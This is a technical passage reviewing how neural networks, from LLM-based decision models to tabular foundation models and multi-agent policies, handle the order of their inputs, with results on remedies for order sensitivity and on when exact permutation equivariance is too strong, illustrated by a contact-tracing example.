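A decision model returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. Other programs act on the result directly, for example to route a customer's request or choose the next tool for an AI agent. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They compared average accuracy over many orderings of the options with worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every ordering tried.

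On a hard knowledge test, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. The loss was larger with longer lists. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when identifying a customer's purpose from 4 options, and 44.2% when there were 151.

Part of that decline comes from how it was measured. Liu and colleagues tried as many orderings as there were options, and the model had to be right in all of them. If each ordering had an independent 1% chance of producing an error, the model would be right every time across 4 orderings for 96% of questions, but across 151 orderings for only 22%. It would be no more sensitive to any single reordering. Errors compound in the same way when a task has many steps. On web tasks of at least five steps, the most robust of the ten models kept 89% of its average success at the first step and 54% by the fifth.

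Estimates for the same model also differ widely. According to *Maya a1* (2026), the decision model Laya changed its answer on 19.7% of 605 English questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that 62% to 77% of reorderings changed Laya's answer on three classification tasks, compared with 6% to 20% for the competing model Jev. The second paper used only 30 examples per task, so I trust its ranking of the two models more than the exact rates.

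*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts the questions that a model answers the same way in every order separately from those it answers correctly in every order. This distinction is useful because a model that always picks the same wrong option is perfectly invariant.

### What the remedies cost

Liu and colleagues also compared eight remedies on a single model, which makes theirs the most useful evidence on what each is worth. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights on 891,107 examples, in which the right option stood equally often in every place, and tested it on seven datasets. The main results are:

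| Remedy | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst ordering (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | |
| Correcting for the average bias of each position | 67.9% | 12.5 | a few extra runs to estimate the bias |
| Two passes over the training data, each in a new order | 68.6% | 9.8 | 2 times the training |
| Four passes, each in a new order | 67.7% | 9.5 | 4 times the training |
| Four passes, always in the same order | 67.1% | 14.2 | 4 times the training |
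| Averaging over 8 random orderings | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 runs per question |
| Shortlisting options, then averaging over orderings | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Encoding each option without sight of the question | 60.5% | 0 | 3.1 times as long per training step |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | no extra training |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1.2 times as long per training step |

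As Hanna and Feng's result suggests, correcting for position bias failed because the correction is the same for every question, while most of the instability varies from question to question.

Shuffled training barely improves on the untreated model, but it does better against a network that saw the same order four times, which is the fairer comparison. That network lost 14.2 points, against 9.5 for the one trained on new orders, so shuffling removed a third of the loss. Repetition seems to make the network more sensitive to order, probably through overfitting, and shuffling does little more than undo that damage. On the three datasets least like the training data, four shuffled passes also lowered average accuracy from 59.5% to 57.1%. The theory of augmentation predicts a larger benefit from a few random orderings, but it covers much simpler estimators than a language model.

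Averaging over two, four and eight orderings cut the loss to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points, but each ordering needs another run. With 151 options, putting each option in every position once takes 151 runs, which raised the time for a typical question from 0.04 to 4.8 seconds.

Tree attention changes positions and masks in essentially the same way as Set-LLM, so that words in one option cannot attend to words in another. A final marker then attends to everything and compares the options. Encoding each option without the question is also invariant, but it loses details that may determine the answer. On "which is not" questions, a network that encoded options this way was right 44% of the time, compared with 68% for the unmodified model.

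Building in the property with tree attention made the trained network more reliable at this scale, but its average accuracy was the same as the untreated network's. This fits the linear example in the previous section, where the restricted model's advantage shrank as data accumulated. Tree attention added little running time for short questions (39 milliseconds against 36) but more for long documents (598 against 413).

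Egressy and Stühmer had tested their version in 2025 on five language models with 1 to 8 billion weights and four multiple-choice datasets. They also changed one of these models, Gemma 2B, step by step, and the results on school science questions show what each part does:

| Version of Gemma 2B | Accuracy in a random order | Accuracy in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 24% |
| Without positional encodings | 36% | 15% |
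| Without positional encodings or causal mask | 32% | 32% |
| With positions counted inside each option | 51% | 51% |
| With a mask that also separates the options | 58% | 58% |
| The same, after extra training on about 10,000 examples | 65% | 65% |

Removing the positional encodings alone left the model sensitive to order, because the causal mask still carried information about it. Removing the mask as well made the model invariant but also unable to use word order, which is why its accuracy was so low. A majority vote of the ordinary model over all 24 orderings reached about 60%, with the same extra training. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the full method beat an ordinary single run in 18 with a random order and in all 20 with the worst order. It beat the majority vote in 16. The full method requires higher numerical precision when the model runs, and some retraining because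 the pretrained weights were learned with the old positions and mask.

Stable-RAG trains a model for consistency without changing its architecture. Zhang and colleagues run the model on all 120 document orders, group the runs by the similarity of the model's internal state just before it answers, and generate one answer per group. They then train the model to favour the most common right answer over the most common wrong one, or to favour "I don't know" if no document contains the answer. On three sets of questions, the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 46% to 52% for a Llama model and from 48% to 50% for a Qwen model. These are gains in accuracy, and the method does not guarantee the same answer for a document order that was not used in training.

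People who use a closed model through its provider can't change its mask or its weights. Paruchuri and colleagues tried prompts instead on the two Gemini models. Asking Gemini-Pro to first restate the evidence in a standard form cut its flip rate on medical text from 30% to 18%. The same request had no effect on Gemini-Flash, or on either model for visual mathematics problems. Voting over three orderings raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, but voting over six raised it only to 64.0%.

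Another method is to ask the model to score each answer separately and take the one with the highest score, which is invariant if the way ties are broken does not depend on order. Hanna and Feng found two problems with this. The models gave round scores, so ties decided the result on about a fifth of the MMLU questions for Llama and Qwen. An option such as "all of the above" also makes no sense alone, and accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points on the 78 questions that contained one. Sorting the options alphabetically before every request would take less computation than any of these methods and make the input identical each time, but the model might then get the same question wrong every time.

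### Models for tables

Models for tables have to handle the order of the rows, the columns and the classes. TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra are Transformers that take in a whole table, in which only some rows have labels, and predict the missing labels without further training. For example, a health office could give such a model last month's contacts with their infection status and this month's without. The same weights must work for any table, so the columns have no fixed meaning, and fever may be column 1 in one table and column 7 in another. The numbering of the classes is also arbitrary, since 1 could stand for infected or for healthy. Reordering the rows or columns should therefore not change each row's prediction, and renumbering the classes should only reorder the class probabilities to match.

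Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, traced how three of these models deal with each kind of order:

| What someone reorders | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | built in, apart from a removable row marker | built in | built in |
| Columns | learned, despite a position code for each group of columns | learned, despite a positional encoding across columns | built in |
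| Class labels | not built in | not built in | not built in |

They then removed the parts that give columns a position. Without its position weights, TabPFNv2 gives exactly the same predictions when someone swaps the two columns of a group or reorders whole groups. TabICLv2 without its positional encoding is exactly invariant to circular shifts, in which the last column becomes the first. Neither edit affected accuracy on their benchmark, nor did enforcing full invariance to column order in any of the three models. This is the best evidence so far that pretraining can teach a network to ignore an order, because the trained models barely used the positional parts they had.

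Column positions help a network distinguish columns whose values are distributed alike. Suppose a network describes each column only by the distribution of its values, and that fever and positive tests are equally common. It then gives the same code to a contact with only a fever and a contact with only a positive test, even though the labels may show that the test matters far more. *TabICL* (2025) keeps such rows distinct by applying its positional encoding just before the step that combines a row's columns. Biloš and colleagues proved that column-invariant designs have a limit of this kind, but found that the released models avoid it in practice by other means.

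Developers compensate for what the architecture does not guarantee by averaging predictions over reordered inputs. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the final prediction combines several runs, each on a differently permuted and transformed copy of the table. The newest part of the model, its last step, predicts a label by comparing the new row with all the labelled rows and taking a weighted average of their labels, so renumbering the classes renumbers its output in the same way. Earlier layers still use a separate learned vector for each class number, so the network as a whole is not equivariant to class order. *TabPFN-MT* (2026) averages over up to 32 versions of the table, with rotated columns and class labels, and reports "marginal but consistent" gains. The versions also differ in how their values are transformed, so the gains may not come from reordering alone.

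### Agents in simulated games

The outbreak studies did not compare policies with and without the symmetry. Research on teams of agents in games comes somewhat closer to this comparison, because it tests many designs in the same simulator. In StarCraft, each unit a policy controls observes a list of allies and enemies in arbitrary order. The decision to move left should not depend on that order, which calls for invariance. If the list is reordered, the decision to attack a particular enemy should move with that enemy to its new position, which calls for equivariance.

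Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *Addressing Permutation Challenges in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept an ordinary policy network and changed only the layers that read the other units and choose among them. One version tried to put the units back into their order at the start of the game, but it did less well because the starting state becomes a poor guide as the game goes on. The other rearranged the network's weights to match the units' current order, and won more often than the competing methods on 68% of the test evaluations. Most of those competitors also had some way of handling order, so the result is better evidence about how to build the symmetry in than about whether to do so.

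*SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) changes the mixing network, which earlier designs had left sensitive to order. During training, this network combines all the agents' scores into one score for the team, which is an invariant task. A plain sum is invariant but can represent only simple kinds of teamwork. QMIX, the common alternative, uses weights that an ordinary network computes from a list of all the units, so the team's score can change with the order of the list even if every agent's own network is equivariant. SPECTra replaces that ordinary network with one based on the Set Transformer. It learned better than two earlier methods, HPN and UPDeT, on StarCraft and a football simulator. The symmetry may not be the whole reason, since SPECTra's agents also use attention to weigh the units they observe, while HPN adds them up.

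### Scale and the lesson of rotations

The strongest case against building symmetry into a network comes from predicting molecular structure. A protein's shape does not depend on the viewing angle, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had a module designed around that fact. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does not have the module. It learns from randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure instead, and predicts how molecules fit together more accurately than AlphaFold 2 did. If a large model can learn rotations from examples, perhaps it can learn permutations too. The lower flip rates of larger language models and the table models' insensitivity to column order also suggest this.

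Augmentation does not make a symmetry exact. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scored how well features in the inner layers of image networks stay aligned under small rotations, shifts and rescalings of the image, with 1 for perfect alignment. In the deepest layer of one network, augmentation raised the score from 0.28 to 0.41. A network's final answer can be more stable than its inner layers, so the score does not measure errors directly.

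The more important difference is how hard each symmetry is to build into a network. An ordinary network breaks rotation symmetry at almost every step. Lippmann and Hamprecht illustrate this with the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating that vector by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which the function turns into (0, 0), whereas a rotation-equivariant function would return (−1, −1). Networks that respect rotations therefore need special layers, and much of the tutorial explains the mathematics behind them. Dropping the requirement makes the program simpler.

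Permutations don't cause this problem. The same activation function turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the swapped input (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which is the swapped output. Any function applied identically to each entry is permutation equivariant, as is attention without positions or masks. For a plain collection such as a cluster of contacts, dropping the symmetry would mean adding something to the network, so a developer can't give up exact symmetry for a simpler network as AlphaFold 3 did.

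Language models are a harder case because they need to use the order of words but ignore the order of options, and this symmetry takes effort to achieve. In Liu and colleagues' results, their tree-attention model with 4 billion weights answered 74.3% of questions correctly in every ordering. The released model d3-mini, which is slightly larger and was trained on different data, had a higher average of 78.9% but fell to 72.7% in its worst ordering. The difference between 72.7% and 74.3% was not statistically significant.

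## Where the requirement is wrong or too strong

Exact equivariance excludes some functions, and a few common tasks need one of them. The simplest case is a tie, where the members are interchangeable but the network cannot give the required answer. In other tasks, the members only look interchangeable or are only partly interchangeable.

### Two identical contacts and one test

Ben and Dan have identical records, and the office has one test for the two of them. Let P be the permutation that swaps their rows. The rows are equal, so the swap leaves the table as it was, PX = X. An equivariant network f then satisfies

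f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X).

Swapping Ben's and Dan's entries leaves the list of outputs unchanged, so the two entries are equal. Either both get a test or neither does, and more training or extra layers can't change that. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) gives the general rule, which also covers rotations, that the output of an equivariant function has at least as much symmetry as its input.

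If the office has a fixed number of tests and the network only supplies scores, the tie is harmless, because a program can pick either person. It matters when the network itself decides how many people to test. Suppose testing either person alone adds 0.10 points, testing the other as well adds only 0.04 (both tests mainly reveal how infectious the original case was), and each test subtracts 0.07. Testing one person gains 0.03. Testing both gains 0.14 − 0.14 = 0, the same as testing nobody. A deterministic equivariant policy can only test both or neither, so it misses the 0.03 gain.

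Nearly identical members are also hard to separate. If Dan's temperature is a tenth of a degree above Ben's, a continuous network gives them almost the same output unless its weights make it very sensitive to small differences. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) therefore suggests that the practical benefit of breaking ties will come mainly from separating similar members, not identical ones.

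### Leaving the choice to chance

A lottery is the obvious remedy. If the network only ranks people, the program can break ties between equal scores by drawing a random number for each person.

Separate lotteries work less well when the network also decides how many people to test. Suppose it gives Ben and Dan a probability of ½ each and the program draws for them independently. Half of the time, exactly one of them gets a test, so the average gain is 0.015 points instead of 0.03.

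The random numbers can also go into the network, as an extra feature. Say Ben draws 0.82 and Dan 0.35. Their rows now differ, and an equivariant network can apply the rule "test whoever has the highest number among people with the same record", which always picks exactly one. Write ε for the column of random numbers and P⁻¹ for the reordering that undoes P. Then

f(PX, ε) = P f(X, P⁻¹ε).

The numbers are independent draws from one distribution, so P⁻¹ε has the same distribution as ε, and the outputs for the reordered table have the same distribution as the reordered outputs. Equivariance now holds for the probabilities but not for the individual choice, and Ben and Dan each have a one-half chance wherever they appear in the list. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) proves this for an equivariant network that receives separate noise for every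 node.

Meirom and colleagues, whose policy ranks people for scarce tests, gave each person random features and then sampled whom to test according to the scores. Random features also help message passing distinguish two groups of three from a ring of six, which it cannot do without them. If everyone carries a different number, a person's number comes back to them after three steps in a group of three but not in the ring. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) cites a proof by Abboud and colleagues that unique identifiers let message-passing networks approximate any function.

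One can also require the whole set of good answers to be equivariant, as *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* does. In this example, that set is {(0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)}. Swapping Ben and Dan exchanges its two elements and leaves the set unchanged, although each element alone breaks the symmetry.

### A weaker definition for equal members

*Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes the definition of equivariance instead. Its example is a function that subtracts 1 from the smaller of two numbers and adds 1 to the larger. The function turns (1, 2) into (0, 3) and (2, 1) into (3, 0), as equivariance requires. But it also turns (0, 0) into (−1, 1), which violates equivariance because swapping the two zeros does not swap the results.

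They call a function multiset-equivariant if for every permutation P₁ there is a permutation P₂ with

P₁X = P₂X and f(P₁X) = P₂ f(X).

When all rows differ, P₂ must equal P₁, so this is the ordinary definition. When Ben and Dan have equal rows, their outputs may come in either order.

Giving the last test to whoever has the smaller row number satisfies this weaker definition, because the test goes to someone with the record Ben and Dan share, whatever the order of the table. That is good enough when the members are objects in a photograph, but a lottery is still fairer when they are people.

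Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on a task that requires separating equal members. The input has 64 items from four classes, and the network must number the items within each class. For example, (a, a, b, b, b) becomes (a0, a1, b0, b1, b2). The table shows how often the network numbered every item correctly.

| Network | Smallest training set | 10 times the data | 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
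| Deep Sets (equivariant) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer without positional encodings (equivariant) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer with random positions | 28.5% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Transformer with ordinary positional encodings | 0% | 46.4% | 94.4% |
| iDSPN (multiset-equivariant) | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

iDSPN starts from an arbitrary set and adjusts it by gradient descent until an invariant encoder gives it the required code. The encoder sorts the values. When two values are equal, sorting must still put one ahead of the other, so the gradient can move equal members in different directions. With a sum in place of the sort, equal members would have equal gradients and would never separate.

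Random features make the task possible in principle, but the Transformer with random positions stayed below 30% even with 100 times the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that members which noise has made different can become similar again in later layers.

### Ties that the network creates

Some networks start from identical blanks. Retrosynthesis is the task of finding molecules from which to make a given product. A diffusion model, which turns noise into an answer step by step, starts this task with blank atoms and receives the product as a separate input. Because the blanks are identical, an equivariant network must give them all the same output.

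*Alignment is Key for Applying Diffusion Models to Retrosynthesis* (Laabid, Rissanen et al., 2024) works out what that output is when the task is to copy the product. In the first step, the best an equivariant network can do is give every blank the product's overall mix of atoms. Ethanol has two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, leaving out hydrogen, so each blank becomes carbon with probability ⅔ and oxygen with probability ⅓. Independent draws give two carbons and one oxygen only four times in nine, and the bonds have the same problem.

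Their remedy is to give each atom of the product its own code and assign that code to one blank atom as well. The network stays equivariant as long as the codes are permuted along with the atoms. The correspondence between atoms is known from the data during training. It is unknown when the model generates an answer, but the blanks are interchangeable, so any assignment of the codes to them leads to the same molecules up to the numbering of their atoms.

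On a standard benchmark, adding the codes raised the share of products for which the model's first suggestion was right from 4.1% to 49.0%. Adding a direct connection from each product atom to its partner in the output raised this share further, to 54.7%. The model without the codes also had 100 steps in which to break the tie gradually.

### Members who only look interchangeable

Lawrence, Xie and Smidt, in their section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), describe two ways to interpret a task whose answer is less symmetric than its input. All the less symmetric answers may be equally good, as with the last test. Or the input may lack a fact that would distinguish the members, in which case choosing an answer at random is the wrong remedy.

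Suppose Ben met the infected person two days ago and Dan met them ten days ago. Neither has symptoms, which usually appear within a week of exposure. Dan is therefore less likely to be infected, but two days is too soon to tell much about Ben. If the table has no column for the day of exposure, their rows are identical and an equivariant network gives them the same risk.

If a clerk enters contacts in order of exposure, the row order contains part of the missing information, which an order-sensitive network could use but an equivariant one could not. The office can keep the equivariant network and add the day of exposure as a column, just as it can add dates to case counts. Ben and Dan then no longer get the same output.

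Any function of an ordered list can be written in equivariant form if the row number is added as a feature. The network sorts the rows by that feature, applies the function, and returns the outputs to their rows. This procedure is equivariant on the table with the added column, so equivariance discards only information that is in the row order but not in the features.

*Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sensors. Each reading is a signal plus noise of variance 1, and the signals have variances 3 and 1. The best estimates multiply the readings by ¾ and ½, so (2, 4) gives (1.5, 2). The swapped readings (4, 2) give (3, 1), but equivariance would require (2, 1.5). If each sensor's signal variance v is an input alongside its reading x, the single rule vx / (v + 1)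 works for both sensors and is equivariant.

The best policy is provably equivariant if reordering does not change the objective, the constraints, or the probability of the unknown quantities given the observed ones. Reordering the antennas of a base station changes that probability because neighbouring antennas receive similar signals, but the users are interchangeable.

Their network computes its attention weights across antennas from the antennas' relative positions. They trained it with 16 antennas and 8 users and compared the total data rate with that of the same design trained for each number of users:

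| Treatment of the antennas | 4 users | 8 users (as in training) | 12 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 53.0% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| Separate weights for each antenna in the early layers | 86.1% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Weights from relative positions | 90.3% | 100% | 98.1% |

Separate weights avoid the false symmetry but need more data, and they tie the network to 16 antennas. Relative positions avoid both problems.

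Some missing facts are about pairs. If Cleo tests positive, Ana, who lives with her, is at greater risk than a contact with the same record who lives elsewhere. A column of household numbers can record this, but the numbers are arbitrary, and a network might treat the 7 in household 7 as a larger quantity than the 3 in household 3. A table of who lives with whom has no such labels, and a message-passing network can use it directly.

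### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the members is equally probable, does not make the members independent. In the simulator of Peng and colleagues, 10.9% of original cases infect each contact with a probability of about 73%, and the others with a probability of 3%. Two contacts of the same case are both infected with probability 0.891 × 0.03² + 0.109 × 0.73², or about 5.9%. If their infections were independent, the probability would be about 1.1%.

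Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this is the general pattern for sequences of zeros and ones that could go on forever and remain exchangeable. Each such sequence behaves as if nature first drew a hidden probability θ and then drew every member independently with that probability:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where k is the number of ones and μ is the distribution of θ. In the simulator, θ is 0.03 or 0.73.

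The theorem gives a statistical reason for the sum in Deep Sets. When members are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply, so the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per member. Each infected contact adds log(0.73 / 0.03), about 3.2, to the log-likelihood ratio for a highly infectious original case, and each uninfected contact subtracts about 1.3. If the office knows who is infected, that total contains all the information the cluster gives about θ.

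The theorem can fail for a finite group. If exactly one of two people is infected, and each is equally likely to be the one, the pair is exchangeable, but no distribution of θ produces it. θ would always have to be 0 because two infections never occur, and also always 1 because two healthy people never occur. More generally, a hidden θ can only make members positively correlated or uncorrelated, while members of a finite group can be negatively correlated. If an office knows that 5 of 15 students are infected, finding one case lowers the probability for everyone else.

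Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that if the k members come from a larger exchangeable population of N, the error of the hidden-θ formula is at most proportional to k/N. The formula is therefore a good approximation for four contacts from a city, but it isn't justified for a household of two that is the whole population.

Equivariance itself needs less. If reordering the records X and the outcomes Y together leaves their joint distribution unchanged, then

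E[Y | X = Px] = P E[Y | X = x],

so the best prediction is equivariant for a group of any size. But shuffling the rows makes every table exchangeable, including one without the day of exposure. Exchangeability therefore cannot show that the table contains everything that distinguishes its members.

### Testing the assumption on data

A test for permutation symmetry must use the rows in the order they arrived. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) propose a test for symmetries in general in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* They transform a random half of the examples, train a small network to tell transformed examples from untouched ones, and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the data have the symmetry, no classifier can do better than 50%.

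Four contacts with different records can be ordered in 24 ways. If the clerk uses m of these orderings equally often, the best possible accuracy is 1 − m/48. This is 98% for a clerk who always sorts by risk, 75% for one who uses 12 orderings, and 50% for one who uses all 24.

Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to rotations of molecules and other three-dimensional objects, and found that several standard data sets strongly favour particular orientations. Equivariant methods still helped on some of these data sets but not on others, particularly those where the orientation predicted the label. An office should therefore also check whether row order predicts infection. If it does, the office should find out what the clerk knew that affected the order and add that information as a column.

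They also analysed linear regression with an invariant target but asymmetric data. When there are more examples than weights, training on transformed copies always helps, while averaging a finished model can increase its error without limit. When there are more weights than examples, as in many neural networks, training on transformed copies can also do harm, because it stops the model from using order-dependent features that correlate with the true cause and can be useful.

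Passing the test proves little, because the classifier may be too weak to detect a pattern. A table that doesn't record which people live together will also pass if the clerk enters people in random order. That omission would show up in the prediction errors, which would tend to have the same sign for people in the same household.

### Symmetry for some reorderings only

In an office's records, the order of the people is often arbitrary while the order of the days matters, so a layer should be equivariant to permutations of the people only. Consider a table with one temperature reading for each of four people on each of seven days. An unrestricted linear layer that maps this table to another of the same size has 784 weights. Equivariance to permutations of both people and days leaves only 4 of them free. Equivariance for people alone leaves 98, because each of the 49 pairs of input day and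 output day has one weight for the person's own value and one for everyone else's. The layer with 98 free weights can treat a fever yesterday differently from a fever last week, which the layer with 4 cannot do.

Members may also be interchangeable within clusters but not across them. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to one cluster and Cleo and Dan to another:

| Allowed reorderings | Free weights in a linear layer |
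|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Within each cluster | 6 |
| Within each cluster, and exchanging the clusters | 3 |
| All | 2 |

Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, obtain all these cases from one fully equivariant network h by giving it a second, fixed input v. If a reordering P leaves v unchanged, then

h(PX, v) = h(PX, Pv) = P h(X, v),

so the network is equivariant to P. The column v = (1, 1, 2, 2) permits swaps within the clusters. A constant column permits everything, and four different numbers permit nothing, which is an ordinary positional encoding. To let the clusters change places as well, v can be a table of pairs that records who shares a cluster.

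Building a symmetry into a network can help even when the symmetry holds only approximately. *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (Huang, Levie and Villar, 2023) studies networks on a fixed graph, such as a graph of road sensors or of the joints of a body. Renumbering the joints together with their links leaves the body unchanged, so it should not affect what any graph network predicts for each joint. But swapping the positions of the left and right hands changes the body, turning a left-handed person into a right-handed one. How far a network should treat such swaps as symmetries therefore depends on the data.

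They answer it for linear regression with a formula that extends the result of Elesedy and Zaidi. For N members with one feature, n training examples, and noise and inputs of variance 1, averaging the fitted map over a group of reorderings lowers the expected error by

(N² − d) / (n − N − 1) − B,

where d is the number of free weights that remain and B is the squared size of the part of the true map that the averaging removes. A larger group leaves fewer weights to estimate but may remove something true.

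Suppose each of the four contacts' outcomes depends on their own record and, with weight 0.3, on that of the other person in their cluster. Averaging over all reorderings replaces the 0.3 with 0.1 for everyone else, so B is 4 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.24. The excess errors are:

| Training examples | No symmetry | Symmetry within clusters | Full symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
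| 25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 105 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

With 15 examples, the false assumption that all four are interchangeable gives the best predictions. With 105 it gives the worst.

Experiments have given mixed results. Goel and colleagues predicted traffic at 207 sensors on Los Angeles highways, treating sensors as interchangeable within groups. The average error differed little between two groups (2.69) and nine (2.77). When the task was to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 16 body joints from two-dimensional ones, every symmetry increased the error. It was about 33 to 35 with no symmetry, 39 to 41 when the network treated left and right as interchangeable for the whole body, and 47 to 49 when it did so separately for each of six pairs of joints.

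Building in too little symmetry is safer than building in too much. In one of Goel and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the network had to find the items common to two lists. They built in only the symmetry under reordering within each list, and the network learned during training that the lists could also be swapped. If the built-in symmetry group is too large, the network cannot make some distinctions, and more data cannot restore them.

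### Approximate symmetry

A network can also follow a symmetry loosely. For a tied-weight layer, this means adding a small unrestricted matrix to λI + γ11ᵀ and penalising the size of the added matrix. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) loosens shift, rotation and scale symmetries in a similar way. It replaces each shared set of weights with a mixture of several sets, whose proportions may vary from place to place, and using fewer sets makes the symmetry stricter.

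King and colleagues designed a network to ignore small transformations and respond to large ones. A slightly tilted 6 is still a 6, but upside down it is a 9. In synthetic experiments with little training data, their network did better than ordinary image networks trained on transformed copies. The same idea would suit records whose order is roughly right, such as reports that sometimes arrive a day late. The output should change little when neighbouring days are swapped and a lot when the whole series is reversed.

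Other designs relax the symmetry to make training easier. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* adds a positional encoding whose weight falls to zero during training, so the finished network is exactly equivariant. Its experiments use networks built for geometric symmetries such as rotation. *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching* (2026) applies an adjustable encoding to networks that generate graphs, on the hypothesis that breaking the symmetry speeds up training but worsens generalisation. It reorders the training graphs at random to counteract the expected loss of generalisation.

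For decisions about people, the relaxation has to be gone by the end of training, because even a small remaining dependence on row number could again put Ben and Dan on different sides of a threshold.
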